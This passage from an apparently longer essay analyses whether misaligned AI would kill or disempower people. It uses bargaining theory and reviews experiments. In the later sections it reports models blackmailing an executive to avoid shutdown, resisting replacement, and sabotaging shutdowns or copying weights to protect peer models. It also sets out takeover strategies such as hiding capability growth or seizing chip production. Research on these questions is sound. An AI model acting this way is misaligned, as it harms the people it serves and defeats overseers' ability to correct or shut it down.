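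Soares replied that his post was only about an AI that doesn't care about people at all. He thinks making an AI care even a tiny amount is almost as hard as solving the whole problem of giving it the right goals. He found it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but thought it might then replace us with an improved imitation, which he counts as killing us. He also expected less fighting over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. Their disagreement is partly about whether AIs would care about people and partly about whether they would have serious competitors. Even if Soares's argument about indifferent AIs is correct, people might survive if such AIs turned out to be rare.

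Ryan Greenblatt gives the most detailed estimates, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He expects that about half of all living people would die after a takeover by misaligned AI and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 per cent. He considers three causes separately.

The largest risk is industrial expansion, which could kill people by boiling the oceans or by using the biosphere for energy and materials. This covers both killing by taking resources and killing as a by-product. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and he starts with an 80 per cent chance that a small motive would be enough. Together these give people roughly a 70 per cent chance of being spared. After adjusting for the possibility that AIs care much more, or don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25 per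 cent chance that expansion kills a large share of people, including a 15 per cent chance of extinction.

The motive to spare people wouldn't have to come from kindness. Greenblatt suggests that other beings, such as aliens the AI might meet later, could reward it for doing so. But a small motive might fail if the AI was so impatient that a month's delay mattered greatly to it, or if competing AIs couldn't agree to slow down. An impatient AI would also gain less from a long campaign to take over, though, so it might be readier to accept a deal.

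Killing people to take or keep power is the cause closest to eliminating a threat. If expansion doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects an AI to kill about a quarter of people for this reason on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction. He thinks less powerful AIs would be more likely to kill many people, because they would have more trouble securing power without doing so. An AI might spare people because it temporarily needed human allies.

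He estimates a 4 per cent chance that AIs will cause extinction because they actively want to kill people or do something equivalent to them. Such a desire is a possible final goal, so it falls outside the three instrumental reasons. On his figures, more than half of the extinction risk comes from industrial expansion, in which an AI could kill everyone without regarding anyone as a threat.

A reader who commented on Greenblatt's notes accepted the structure of his argument but gave no more than a 10 to 15 per cent chance that an AI would care even a little about people. As an example of slight concern, the reader described an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and can get 1,000 from each star. It would give up 8 million stars to avoid killing 8 billion people, but it wouldn't give people a star of their own if their use of it would be worth only 10 to the AI. The reader thought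 training was far more likely to leave an AI wanting crude simulations of people who praised it all day.

None of these figures rests on much evidence. Christiano and Soares each said that they hadn't thought about the question very much, and Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort". In comments on Soares's post, Greenblatt has at different times put the chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people at 50 per cent, about a third and 20 per cent. The estimates are more useful for showing which assumptions matter, above all how much AIs would care about people and whether they would compete with one another.

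Levin argues in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that Greenblatt underestimates human resistance. He thinks people would fight back, so they are unlikely to die passively as industry spreads around them unless they lose all their power almost at once. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. If he is right, far more would depend on whether AIs saw people as a threat.

Resistance might also fail without everyone dying. A researcher at RAND, an American policy institute, wrote in Scientific American that a team there had studied whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change, and had concluded that it would be very hard, though not impossible. That lowers *q* for an AI that tries to kill everyone. But an AI that only wanted to end people's ability to interfere could leave many of them alive, for instance by destroying the factories that make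 advanced computer chips and preventing anyone from rebuilding them.

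## Bargaining, trade and pre-emption between agents that can harm each other

People who expected an AI to destroy their chip factories would try to stop it first. So far we have treated the chance of interference as a fixed number, like the chance of a flood. When both sides can plan, each has to predict what the other will do, and each can offer something in return for peace.

### Why fighting is a puzzle

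Political scientists have studied this problem in wars between states. War destroys things of value, so both sides would have been better off agreeing to the same result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks what stops rational leaders, who can foresee this, from making such an agreement.

His model fits the two programs in the data centre. Call the pi program A and the weather program B, and let the prize be all the processors, worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*, and fighting costs them *c_A* and *c_B*. A fight is therefore worth *p* − *c_A* to A and 1 − *p* − *c_B* to B. Both prefer a peaceful division if A's share *x* satisfies

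*p* − *c_A* < *x* < *p* + *c_B*.

If A and B fight over a prize worth 1, A would win with probability 0.7, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting, then a fight is worth 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B. Any split that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 is better for both than fighting. The width of this range equals their combined losses from fighting, so a deal exists however unequal the two sides are.

Peace in this model means only that nobody fights, so the deal may be very bad for the weaker side. If the pi program would win 95 per cent of the time, a fight would be worth −0.05 to the weather program, so it would do better to hand over every processor than to fight.

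The result requires that each outcome has a true probability, even if both sides misjudge it. It also requires that neither side enjoys gambling and that they can divide the prize in any proportion. Fearon thinks these assumptions are mild. If they hold, a stronger side's chance of victory can't by itself explain why it attacks.

### Bluffing and indivisible prizes

Two sides can fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win. Suppose the pi program estimates its chance of winning at 0.7 and the weather program estimates its own at 0.6. If the pi program won't accept less than 0.6 of the processors and the weather program won't accept less than 0.5, no split can satisfy both, because those shares add up to more than the total.

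Agents that misjudge each other's strength could avoid fighting by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its own strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, many Russians thought little of Japan's army. Fearon argues that the Japanese could not correct them by announcing how good it was, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it. Explaining how they planned to win might also have spoiled the plan.

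Fearon proves a related result about demands. Suppose the pi program would win with probability 0.7, at a cost of 0.1, and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. It doesn't know what fighting would cost the weather program, but thinks that any figure between 0 and 0.3 is equally likely. A demand for 0.7 is safe, since the weather program never gains by refusing it. If the pi program demands 0.8 instead, the weather program fights a third of the time, whenever its cost is below 0.1. On average the pi program then gets

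⅓ × 0.6 + ⅔ × 0.8 = 0.73,

which is more than 0.7 and the best it can do. It rationally accepts a one-in-three risk of a fight. Letting the weather program state its cost beforehand doesn't help, because it would claim a low cost whether or not it had one.

Two sides may fight because a prize seems impossible to share. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon finds this explanation weaker than the others, because the sides can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. The programs could take the processors on alternate nights.

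*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. If that is right, we can use Fearon's model to identify situations where fighting is more likely, but not to predict which of them will lead to it.

### When one side is growing stronger

Two sides that know everything about each other may still be unable to trust each other's promises. Suppose the programs divide the processors afresh each year, and each values next year's processors at 0.9 times this year's. If they fight, the winner keeps all the processors from then on, and each side loses 0.1 once. The pi program's chance of winning is 0.7 this year, but an upgrade will raise it permanently to 0.95 next year.

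If the weather program fights now, it has a 0.3 chance of winning a stream of processors worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …, which is 10. Fighting is therefore worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.1 = 2.9. If it waits, the pi program will be able to demand 0.96 of the processors every year, since the weather program would gain nothing by fighting over the remaining 0.04. Even if the pi program gives up every processor this year, peace is worth at most

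1 + (0.9 × 0.04) / (1 − 0.9) = 1.36

to the weather program, so it attacks.

Both programs would do better if the pi program always left its rival 0.3 of the processors. The weather program would get 3 and the pi program 7, compared with 2.9 and 6.9 from fighting. But after the upgrade, the pi program would gain by breaking that promise, and no court can enforce the deal. Neither program is hostile or mistaken about the other's goal. As Fearon stresses, the declining side may fight even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it would have to accept worse peace terms later.

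The size of the jump matters. In Fearon's model, the declining side attacks if

δ*p₂* − *p₁* > *c_B*(1 − δ)²,

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the rising side's chances of winning before and after the change, and δ is the discount factor, here 0.9. An upgrade that raised the pi program's chance only to 0.75 would not cause a fight, because the weather program could get up to 3.16 by waiting. Even the full rise to 0.95 could be peaceful if it came in yearly steps, to 0.77, 0.85, 0.94 and then 0.95. The pi program would have to give up more than nine-tenths of the processors in each of the first three years, but it would still end up with 7.1 in total, more than it would get from a fight.

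So a rising power can have a reason to slow its own growth. For a similar reason, Fearon notes, states in earlier centuries sometimes let their neighbours make compensating gains. In 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing army, and Russia could not credibly promise to stay restrained in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war, though he doesn't think it caused the First World War on its own.

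### Fear of a surprise attack

A promise not to attack is also hard to believe when striking first brings a large advantage. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Expecting to meet again doesn't help, because whoever is killed can't retaliate later.

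Suppose the pi program would win 85 per cent of fights if it attacked first and 55 per cent if the weather program did. The pi program would attack unless it had at least 0.75 of the processors, and the weather program would attack if the pi program had more than 0.65, so no division would satisfy both. A stable division exists only if striking first changes the chance of winning by less than the two programs' combined costs of fighting. In this case, it changes the chance by 0.3, and the combined costs are 0.2.

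Fearon doubts that this extreme case has been common. European leaders had lived in peace with the same weapons for years before 1914, and even in that year striking first had political disadvantages. He thinks first-strike advantages more often raise the risk of war by narrowing the range of possible deals. Software might be closer to the gunslingers if one program could delete another before it responded. Backups would then help keep the peace, because a program would have less reason to strike first at a rival that could restore itself.

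In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which two sides that both prefer peace may attack because each fears the other will. Suppose that peace is worth 10 to each program, attacking while the rival waits is worth 8, attacking at the same time as the rival is worth 4, and waiting while the rival attacks is worth 0. Each program does better by waiting if its rival also waits. But if it thinks the chance that the other will attack is *q*, waiting is worth 10(1 − *q*) and attacking is worth 8(1 − *q*) + 4*q*, so it should attack once *q* exceeds one third. The other program knows this, so it has to consider whether its rival's estimate of *q* is that high, and whether its rival suspects the same of it.

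According to Fearon, the political scientist Robert Powell replied that rational adversaries would not fall into such a spiral. Fearon thinks that two states could easily talk their way out of one. That is reassuring only if each side trusts what the other says and is confident that the other is rational. Two new kinds of machine, or a machine and the people who built it, might have little basis for that trust or confidence.

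### People and AI as the two sides

Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, complains that writers on AI risk have neglected the possibility that an artificial general intelligence, an AI with broadly human abilities, would see people as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. Bostrom had mentioned such threats in 2012, but only in passing. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses Fearon's model to analyze the possibility. He assumes that the AI systems have goals that conflict with people's and are roughly as powerful as humanity. He writes that the model is of little use for understanding a vastly stronger AI, because people who step on anthills don't bargain with ants.

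Goldstein expects people and AI to disagree about who would win a war between them. Nobody can convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of military victory, and there has been no earlier war between people and machines to learn from. Biological weapons might do nothing to software. The two sides might also reason differently from the same evidence. People who think of AI as a tool might not consider bargaining with it, and might be certain they would win.

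He also expects power to shift quickly. AI systems improve as developers train them with more data and computing power, some abilities seem to appear suddenly, and AI could speed up its own development. People would be in the position of the weather program in the worked example, with the better reason to attack now. An AI that predicted this could strike first or hide how fast it was improving. Hiding would spare it an early attack but leave people with a worse estimate of its strength, which can also make bargaining fail. The AI would then have a reason to eliminate people because they had a reason to stop it while they could, not because it hated them or wanted their resources.

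The most obvious agreements between humans and an AI would themselves shift power. Fearon describes the same problem with strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. Goldstein argues that an off switch is like those islands, because an AI that accepts one becomes weaker in every later negotiation. Allowing an AI to improve itself would instead make it stronger, and he sees no obvious compromise, because even limited permission would shift some power.

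He may be too pessimistic about self-improvement. In Fearon's model, a small enough shift in power doesn't cause a fight, so people and an AI might agree on improvements in stages, with concessions at each stage. People would have to measure the AI's abilities well enough to know when a stage was over. An off switch is harder to divide, though people could have one that stopped only some of an AI's machines.

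A fight without recognisable limits could turn into an attempt at elimination. Schelling argued that enemies keep wars limited by stopping at conspicuous places, such as a coastline, or by refusing to use a whole class of weapon. These limits are focal points, meaning that each side expects the other to notice them. Goldstein thinks that people and AI would share few of them. An AI may have no civilians or cities that we could spare in return for it sparing ours, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. He suggests creating focal points in advance, for instance by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each human city to a computing cluster. He also proposes better tests of AI abilities and a cap on how fast those abilities grow.

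The cap fits Fearon's model best, since it prevents the jump in power that makes promises worthless. An AI might even welcome the cap if the alternative was an immediate war that it could lose. But the cap also has to bind competing AI developers, who might each gain by letting their own system grow faster.

### Enforceable rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose to change both sides' incentives through law. They begin with an AI whose goals differ from its owner's. The law treats it as property, so its owner may delete or retrain it at will, and the state will help if the AI resists. The AI therefore has a reason to disempower its owner and everyone who would take the owner's side. They represent the situation with illustrative payoffs:

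| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

For people, "attack" includes shutting the AI down or changing its goal. Whatever the other side does, each side gets more by attacking, so both attack and each gets 1,000, when each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

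Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects deletion. They also reject a simple right not to be deleted. If people still made the AI work for them but treated it better, so that the AI got 1,500 and they kept 3,500, the AI would do better to obey than to attack. But this depends heavily on the payoffs, because the AI must get more than 1,000 or it will fight, and people must keep more than 3,000 or they would rather not exploit it. If a successful attack on a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there wouldn't be enough to satisfy both conditions. The AI would also have reason to expect people to withdraw the right later, since every improvement in its treatment is a loss to them.

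Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. A contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, because the destroyed side could not sue. But courts could enforce ordinary trades, such as computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Each trade makes both sides better off, and a side that destroys its partner loses all future trades with it.

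With their payoffs, an AI that expects people to leave it alone gains 2,000 by attacking. If it values each year's payoff at 0.9 times the previous year's, trade worth more than 200 a year to it would remove that gain. Trade doesn't change the AI's choice if it expects an attack, since it still gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by waiting. Peace and war would then both be stable, as in Schelling's example, and the outcome would depend on what each side expected. Salib and Goldstein suggest that law could help with this too, by giving both sides an obvious peaceful arrangement to expect.

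They also argue that trade avoids the problem of shifting power because it adds value instead of transferring it. Fearon's model gives a reason to doubt this, because the upgraded pi program takes everything beyond what the weather program could get by fighting, and could take any gains from trade too. People might therefore still prefer to attack an AI that was about to overtake them. Contract rights would solve this only if courts could still enforce them against a much stronger AI.

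### Whether trade would protect people

The proposal assumes that people would have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage would keep this true for much longer than many expect, even after AI surpassed people at every valuable task. Barnett (2024) shared an earlier version of their paper in a forum post, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, and wrote that it matched many of his own thoughts.

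Suppose an AI can write 100 programs or inspect 20 machines in an hour, while a person can write one program or inspect one machine. The AI is better at both, but in the time it takes to inspect one machine, it could write five programs, while the person could write only one. If the AI gives the person three programs for each inspection, each ends up with two more programs than if they had worked separately.

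The comparative advantage argument compares trading with leaving each other alone. An AI deciding whether to eliminate someone would also consider what it could do with the resources that keep the person alive. If the person makes ten inspections a day, they save the AI at most the time it needs to produce 50 programs. If the land and energy that support the person for a day could run the AI for another hour, it could produce 100 programs. Even free labour would then be worth less to the AI than the worker's upkeep. Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade is better than none if arranging it takes little enough effort, but the resulting wage may be too low to live on. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their numbers fell dramatically, as Soares noted.

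Defenders of trade can answer that the AI doesn't own the land and energy. If it had to buy or rent them, people could live on that income even when their labour was worth very little. The AI could avoid paying only by seizing the resources, which might provoke a damaging fight. This is a good reply while people or courts can defend the property. Property rights would then protect people at least as much as the value of their work did, and an AI strong enough to ignore the courts could ignore both the rights and the work.

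Salib and Goldstein similarly limit their argument to AI systems of moderate power, for which an all-out conflict would be risky. They accept that a much stronger system might need nothing from people and face no danger in attacking them, but they think even some superintelligent systems might still find human work valuable. Eliminating people would be wasteful for an AI that would lose more in future trade than it could gain from their resources. Whether it would depends on how easily it could replace human work and what else it could do with those resources.

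In the comments on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, one reader thinks AI systems would plausibly compromise with people, because many social scientists think war is usually the worse choice. Another expects that a sufficiently powerful agent, human or AI, would try to take control if it cared nothing for others. This reader finds the outcome hard to predict if the agent is divided or cares a little. If many AI systems had different goals, some might defend a profitable arrangement against others that wanted to end it.

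### One AI against another

A new AI could be a more serious threat to an existing one than people are. It might want the same computers, think as fast and soon become stronger. Suppose the new AI would have a 5 per cent chance of winning a fight this year and a 60 per cent chance from next year on. With the same costs and discounting as before, fighting now is worth 9.4 to the existing AI, while peace is worth at most 4.51. The existing AI therefore has a strong reason to attack before its rival becomes stronger, even if the rival would later prefer to bargain.

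A new AI system can threaten an older one without taking any action. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company would get much more value from an AI whose goals overlapped with its own by 80 per cent than from one with a 40 per cent overlap. The company would therefore have a reason to delete the older system once a better-matched one existed.

Fighting each new system as it appeared would be risky, so an established AI might prefer to stop people from building more. This is the reasoning behind Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that a superintelligence would want to end people's ability to create competitors. The AI could do this without killing anyone, by taking control of chip production, sabotaging training runs, or supporting laws against building more powerful systems. Many people might want such laws for their own reasons. Salib and Goldstein also think the first AGI could plausibly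 draw investment away from further ones, which might leave it with fewer projects to stop. But if people kept trying, and the AI could not watch every laboratory, permanently disabling the people who knew how to build a rival might look safer to it than relying on a ban.

Two established systems could instead divide the available resources, and they might have better ways of making agreements than states do. If each could inspect the other's code, it would be harder for either to bluff about its strength or intentions. They could also avoid broken promises by replacing themselves with a single successor that pursued both goals in agreed proportions. If the pi program and the weather program built a successor that always gave 70 per cent of the processors to digits and 30 per cent to forecasts, they would get 7 and 3, the division that neither could trust the other to keep. The successor would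 have no reason to change the proportions, because keeping to them would be its goal.

Such a merger would be difficult. Each program would have to check that the code it saw was the code the other was running, and that the successor would work as designed. Either might also attack while the other was giving up control of its machines. Merging would be easier for copies of one system with identical goals. Salib and Goldstein suggest that millions of such copies, if they could coordinate, would be best described as a single decision-maker.

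Bostrom calls a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level a "singleton". One AI could create a singleton by defeating its rivals, or several could create one by agreement. An agreement would at least spare people a war between AI systems, which Christiano considered the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. But the AI systems would not need to include people in the agreement, and could then use their combined power against people. Goldstein suggests building AI systems with very different designs to make it harder for them to act together. That might make a joint attack on people less likely, but it could also make it harder for the systems to keep peace with one another.

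## What agents have done to rivals and obstacles in experiments

In 2017, researchers at DeepMind found that agents can learn to remove a rival without working out what they would gain or lose by fighting. These agents were much simpler than AI systems that inspect each other's code or merge into one successor, which do have to work that out.

### Tagging a rival to get more apples

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) put two agents in a small grid world called Gathering. Each agent earns one point for every apple it collects, and a new apple appears in the same place after a fixed delay. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead. Hitting the other agent twice "tags" it, which removes it from the game for a set time but earns no points.

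The agents at first acted at random. Each had a small neural network that learned to predict the points that would follow each action, and each treated the other agent as part of its surroundings. After 40 million steps of training, Leibo and colleagues measured how often the agents fired while both were in the game. They fired often when apples grew back slowly or tagging removed a rival for a long time, and less when apples were plentiful or tagged rivals soon returned.

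Some invented numbers show why. Suppose apples grow back at 0.4 per step and one agent can collect at most 0.5 per step. Two peaceful agents get 0.2 each per step. If one of them spends ten steps aiming its beam and collects nothing meanwhile, it loses 2 apples. If its rival then disappears for 25 steps, the attacker collects an extra 0.2 apples per step, or 5 in all, for a net gain of 3. But if apples grow back at 1 per step, each agent already collects them as fast as it can, so an attacker would lose 5 apples while aiming and gain none. Leibo and colleagues found that when apples were very abundant, even agents that gave great weight to future rewards didn't learn to tag.

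Nobody gave these agents a motive to attack, so the experiment is good evidence that competition for resources can by itself give an agent a reason to remove a rival. It is much weaker evidence about whether the agents had a concept of a rival. Each agent saw its opponent as red, and its network may have learned only that firing at red squares tends to precede more apples. Leibo and colleagues say that their agents model only the behaviour that arises "by habit". The beam also had no use in the game except tagging, and a tagged agent comes back, so tagging isn't elimination.

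Tagging could also be defensive. Leibo and colleagues matched agents trained where apples were scarce against agents trained where apples were plentiful. When the resulting payoffs formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. An aggressive agent facing a peaceful one had the apples largely to itself. Two aggressive agents kept tagging each other, but each got some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never did.

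Agents that gave more weight to the future tagged rivals more often, because the extra apples come only after the rival has gone. An apple 25 steps away is worth 78 per cent of an apple now if the discount factor is 0.99 per step, but only 7 per cent if it is 0.9.

Agents with larger networks also tagged more, but they weren't more aggressive in general. In a second game, Wolfpack, two agents hunt a prey and earn more reward if both are near when one of them catches it. Agents with larger networks cooperated more in this game. Leibo and colleagues explain both results by how hard each behaviour is to learn. Hitting a moving rival is harder than picking up apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. Larger networks let the agents learn the harder behaviour, which earned more reward.

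Researchers still use Gathering. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), language models write the policies for agents that face the same choice between sharing the apples and attacking to monopolise them.

### Language models running out of energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) used language models as the agents in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of simple agents competing for resources. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, gains 50 by reaching a food source, and dies when its energy runs out. It can share energy with nearby agents, or kill them and take their energy. The prompt includes these rules but no goal.

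In the harshest version, two agents start next to each other with 20 units each, and there is no food. Masumori and Ikegami ran it with eight models, then repeated it with one sentence added to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game."

| Model | Attacked (%) | Attacked, told it was a game (%) | Shared (%) | Shared, told it was a game (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
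| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 100 |

One attacker sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." In many other trials, the two agents searched for food together until both died.

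Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o's fall from 83 to 17 per cent was a drop from five attacks to one. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 8 per cent of the time even if the added sentence had no effect. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash are even less certain, because Masumori and Ikegami's text and table disagree about the direction of the change. They also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

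An agent that stays still lives for about 20 steps on its own energy, and killing its neighbour could nearly double that. The prompt mentioned food sources, so the agent might have attacked to gain time to find one. But according to instrumental convergence, an agent will protect itself because it has something to achieve, and these agents had nothing to achieve. Their attacks must have had another cause, such as a desire to survive for its own sake or a habit of writing what a starving character would do.

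Masumori and Ikegami consider the attacks evidence of "genuine survival instincts". They think GPT-4o's restraint in the game version supports this, since it suggests that the model wasn't just playing a game before. But GPT-4o may have been continuing different kinds of story in different ways, which would explain the change at least as well. The prompt encouraged storytelling by telling agents that they could die and asking them to describe their "thoughts and feelings". Its most violent phrase, "attack and kill", probably didn't cause the attacks, because milder wordings gave similar results in preliminary tests. Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival, and leave open whether the behaviour reflects real goals or sophisticated pattern matching.

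In another test, the researchers told each agent to fetch treasure, sometimes by a safe route and sometimes across a poisoned area where it would soon die. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each complied in all the safe trials but only a third of the poisoned ones. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. An agent that wanted only the treasure would gain nothing by refusing to cross the poison and staying alive without it, so the refusals look more like caution for its own sake than a means to the assigned goal.

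### Blackmail to prevent a replacement

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment* by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, a study described in Chin (2026), *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*. The study gave 16 models from several companies a goal and a person who stood in its way. Each model was in charge of a fictional firm's email and had an ordinary business task. It then read that an executive planned to shut it down later that day and that he was having an affair. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Sofroniew and colleagues used a similar test when they made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more "desperate".

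According to Chin, most of the models resorted to blackmail, corporate spying or something similar once the researchers removed the less harmful options. Telling a model not to blackmail anyone or leak information reduced the behaviour but didn't end it. Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when, in its written reasoning, it treated the situation as real than when it treated it as a test.

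The model's blackmail was an ultimatum. If it worked, the executive could no longer interfere, but he would still be alive and in his job. Blackmail is a milder way to deal with an obstacle than killing, but it depends on the executive's cooperation.

Anthropic hadn't seen such behaviour in real use. A member of its alignment-science team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the blackmail exercise was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people", especially policymakers. A scenario chosen partly for its vividness can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but not how often one would attempt it in an ordinary office.

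Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has passed the test with a score of zero (The Next Web, 2026). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's work on the problem. Chin reports that training on safety principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65 to 19 per cent.

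A model that scores zero on a blackmail test may have learned only how to behave in that situation. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on prompts very similar to the test greatly reduced blackmail but didn't improve behaviour on a separate assessment. Training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's principles did improve behaviour on that assessment, even though this material looked nothing like the test.

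In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found that newer models from across the industry failed in other ways, by sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. Chin takes this as a sign that the motive behind the blackmail remains and now leads to other behaviour. The cases don't establish this, because a model can help a user commit fraud without protecting itself or its goal.

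### Judging one's own replacement

The blackmail test relies on a dramatic plot. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) used a much less dramatic scenario, a decision about a software upgrade. They told a model that it was the system in use and showed it benchmark scores for itself and a possible replacement. In a separate run, they told the same model that it was the replacement and showed it the same scores. They measured how often the model recommended itself in both roles.

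A model with a high standard for upgrades isn't necessarily biased, because switching systems takes effort and can go wrong. But it should apply the same standard whether it is the current system or the proposed replacement. If it requires an improvement of 3 points as the current system but only 1 point as the replacement, it contradicts itself whenever the improvement is between 1 and 3 points. That would be 40 per cent of cases if improvements were spread evenly from 0 to 5 points.

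Migliarini and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,000 scenarios about whether to replace one model with another. Each model took both roles, first as the model facing replacement and then as the proposed replacement. The replacement always had the higher average score, by up to 5 points. The rate at which models reversed their judgement to favour their own role was 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4, 61.3 for GPT-5.2, 20.3 for GPT-5.1 and 3.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. More than half of the models exceeded 40 per cent. When facing replacement, models often invented integration costs and operational risks that they dismissed in the other role.

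The models' bias toward themselves was strongest when the replacement's advantage was below 2 points. It shrank as the advantage grew, and many models favoured the replacement when the evidence for it was clear. The example with two standards would produce the same pattern, because a model in either role favours the upgrade when the advantage is above 3 points. Some of the bias remained even when the system in use was a known security risk that sometimes produced malicious code.

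It isn't clear that the models were trying to preserve themselves, since a model told to play a role may argue for that role's side. Migliarini and colleagues tried to rule out ordinary caution by asking each model to judge the same systems as an outsider. The models' verdicts as outsiders agreed much better with their verdicts as the replacement than with their verdicts as the system in use, so most of the bias seemed to come from resisting replacement. But the replacement was always better on average, so a model that merely argued for it would often have been right. Scenarios in which the replacement was worse would show whether models also promote themselves when they play the replacement.

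Migliarini and colleagues present the bias as a possible sign of instrumental convergence. But an agent whose only goal was to serve the company would favor a successor that could serve it better. Instrumental reasoning would explain the refusals only if the model had some other goal that its successor wouldn't serve.

More reasoning generally reduced the bias. The rate for gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, fell from 69.8 per cent with little reasoning to 37.9 per cent with a lot. If careful planning were producing the bias, one might expect more reasoning to increase it. The extra reasoning may also have helped the models detect that they were being tested. When Migliarini and colleagues told the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B "This is an evaluation", its rate dropped from 33.2 to 19.7 per cent.

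A low rate of bias is also hard to interpret. In a further test with real model names and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some with worse scores, so it may have been deferring to the challenger instead of weighing the evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose its own successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89 per cent of trials but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 per cent, although Migliarini and colleagues considered Claude the stronger system. They found a similar effect in Qwen3-30B, whose bias fell by 8.7 points without reasoning and 16.5 points with reasoning when they described the replacement as a fine-tuned version of itself, and rose by about 5 points when they mentioned a competitor.

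### Protecting other models

Another AI system needn't be a rival. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports tests of eight models in scenarios that involved shutting down another AI. Nobody told the models to protect the other AI. They learned only that it existed and how they had interacted with it before. All eight sometimes disobeyed their instructions in order to protect it. They introduced deliberate errors into their answers, changed settings to disable a shutdown, pretended to comply, or copied the other model's weights elsewhere. The rates of these behaviours reached 99 per cent in some cases. The research came from the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses (Fortune, 2026).

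An agent could have an instrumental reason to save a helpful partner that was about to disappear. This may partly explain the models' behaviour, since they protected cooperative partners more. They also protected partners that they recognised as uncooperative, which is harder to explain as a means to their assigned goals. The researchers, quoted in Fortune (2026), suggested that models may have picked up a human tendency to protect others. They also considered a general reluctance to harm other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity".

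These results are compatible with the upgrade study, in which many models argued against a system that would replace them. In this study, the other system took nothing from the model. GPT-5.2 was among the more self-serving models in the upgrade study and among the protective ones here, so whether a model treats another AI as a rival may depend heavily on how the situation presents that AI.

These models eliminated nobody, but their behaviour suggests that an operator who threatens one AI system could face opposition from another that she doesn't threaten. The models also protected themselves more strongly when another AI was present. Goldstein's proposal to make AI systems very different from one another might prevent such alliances, but only if models help each other because they are alike, rather than because they are reluctant to harm any agent.

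### Three explanations

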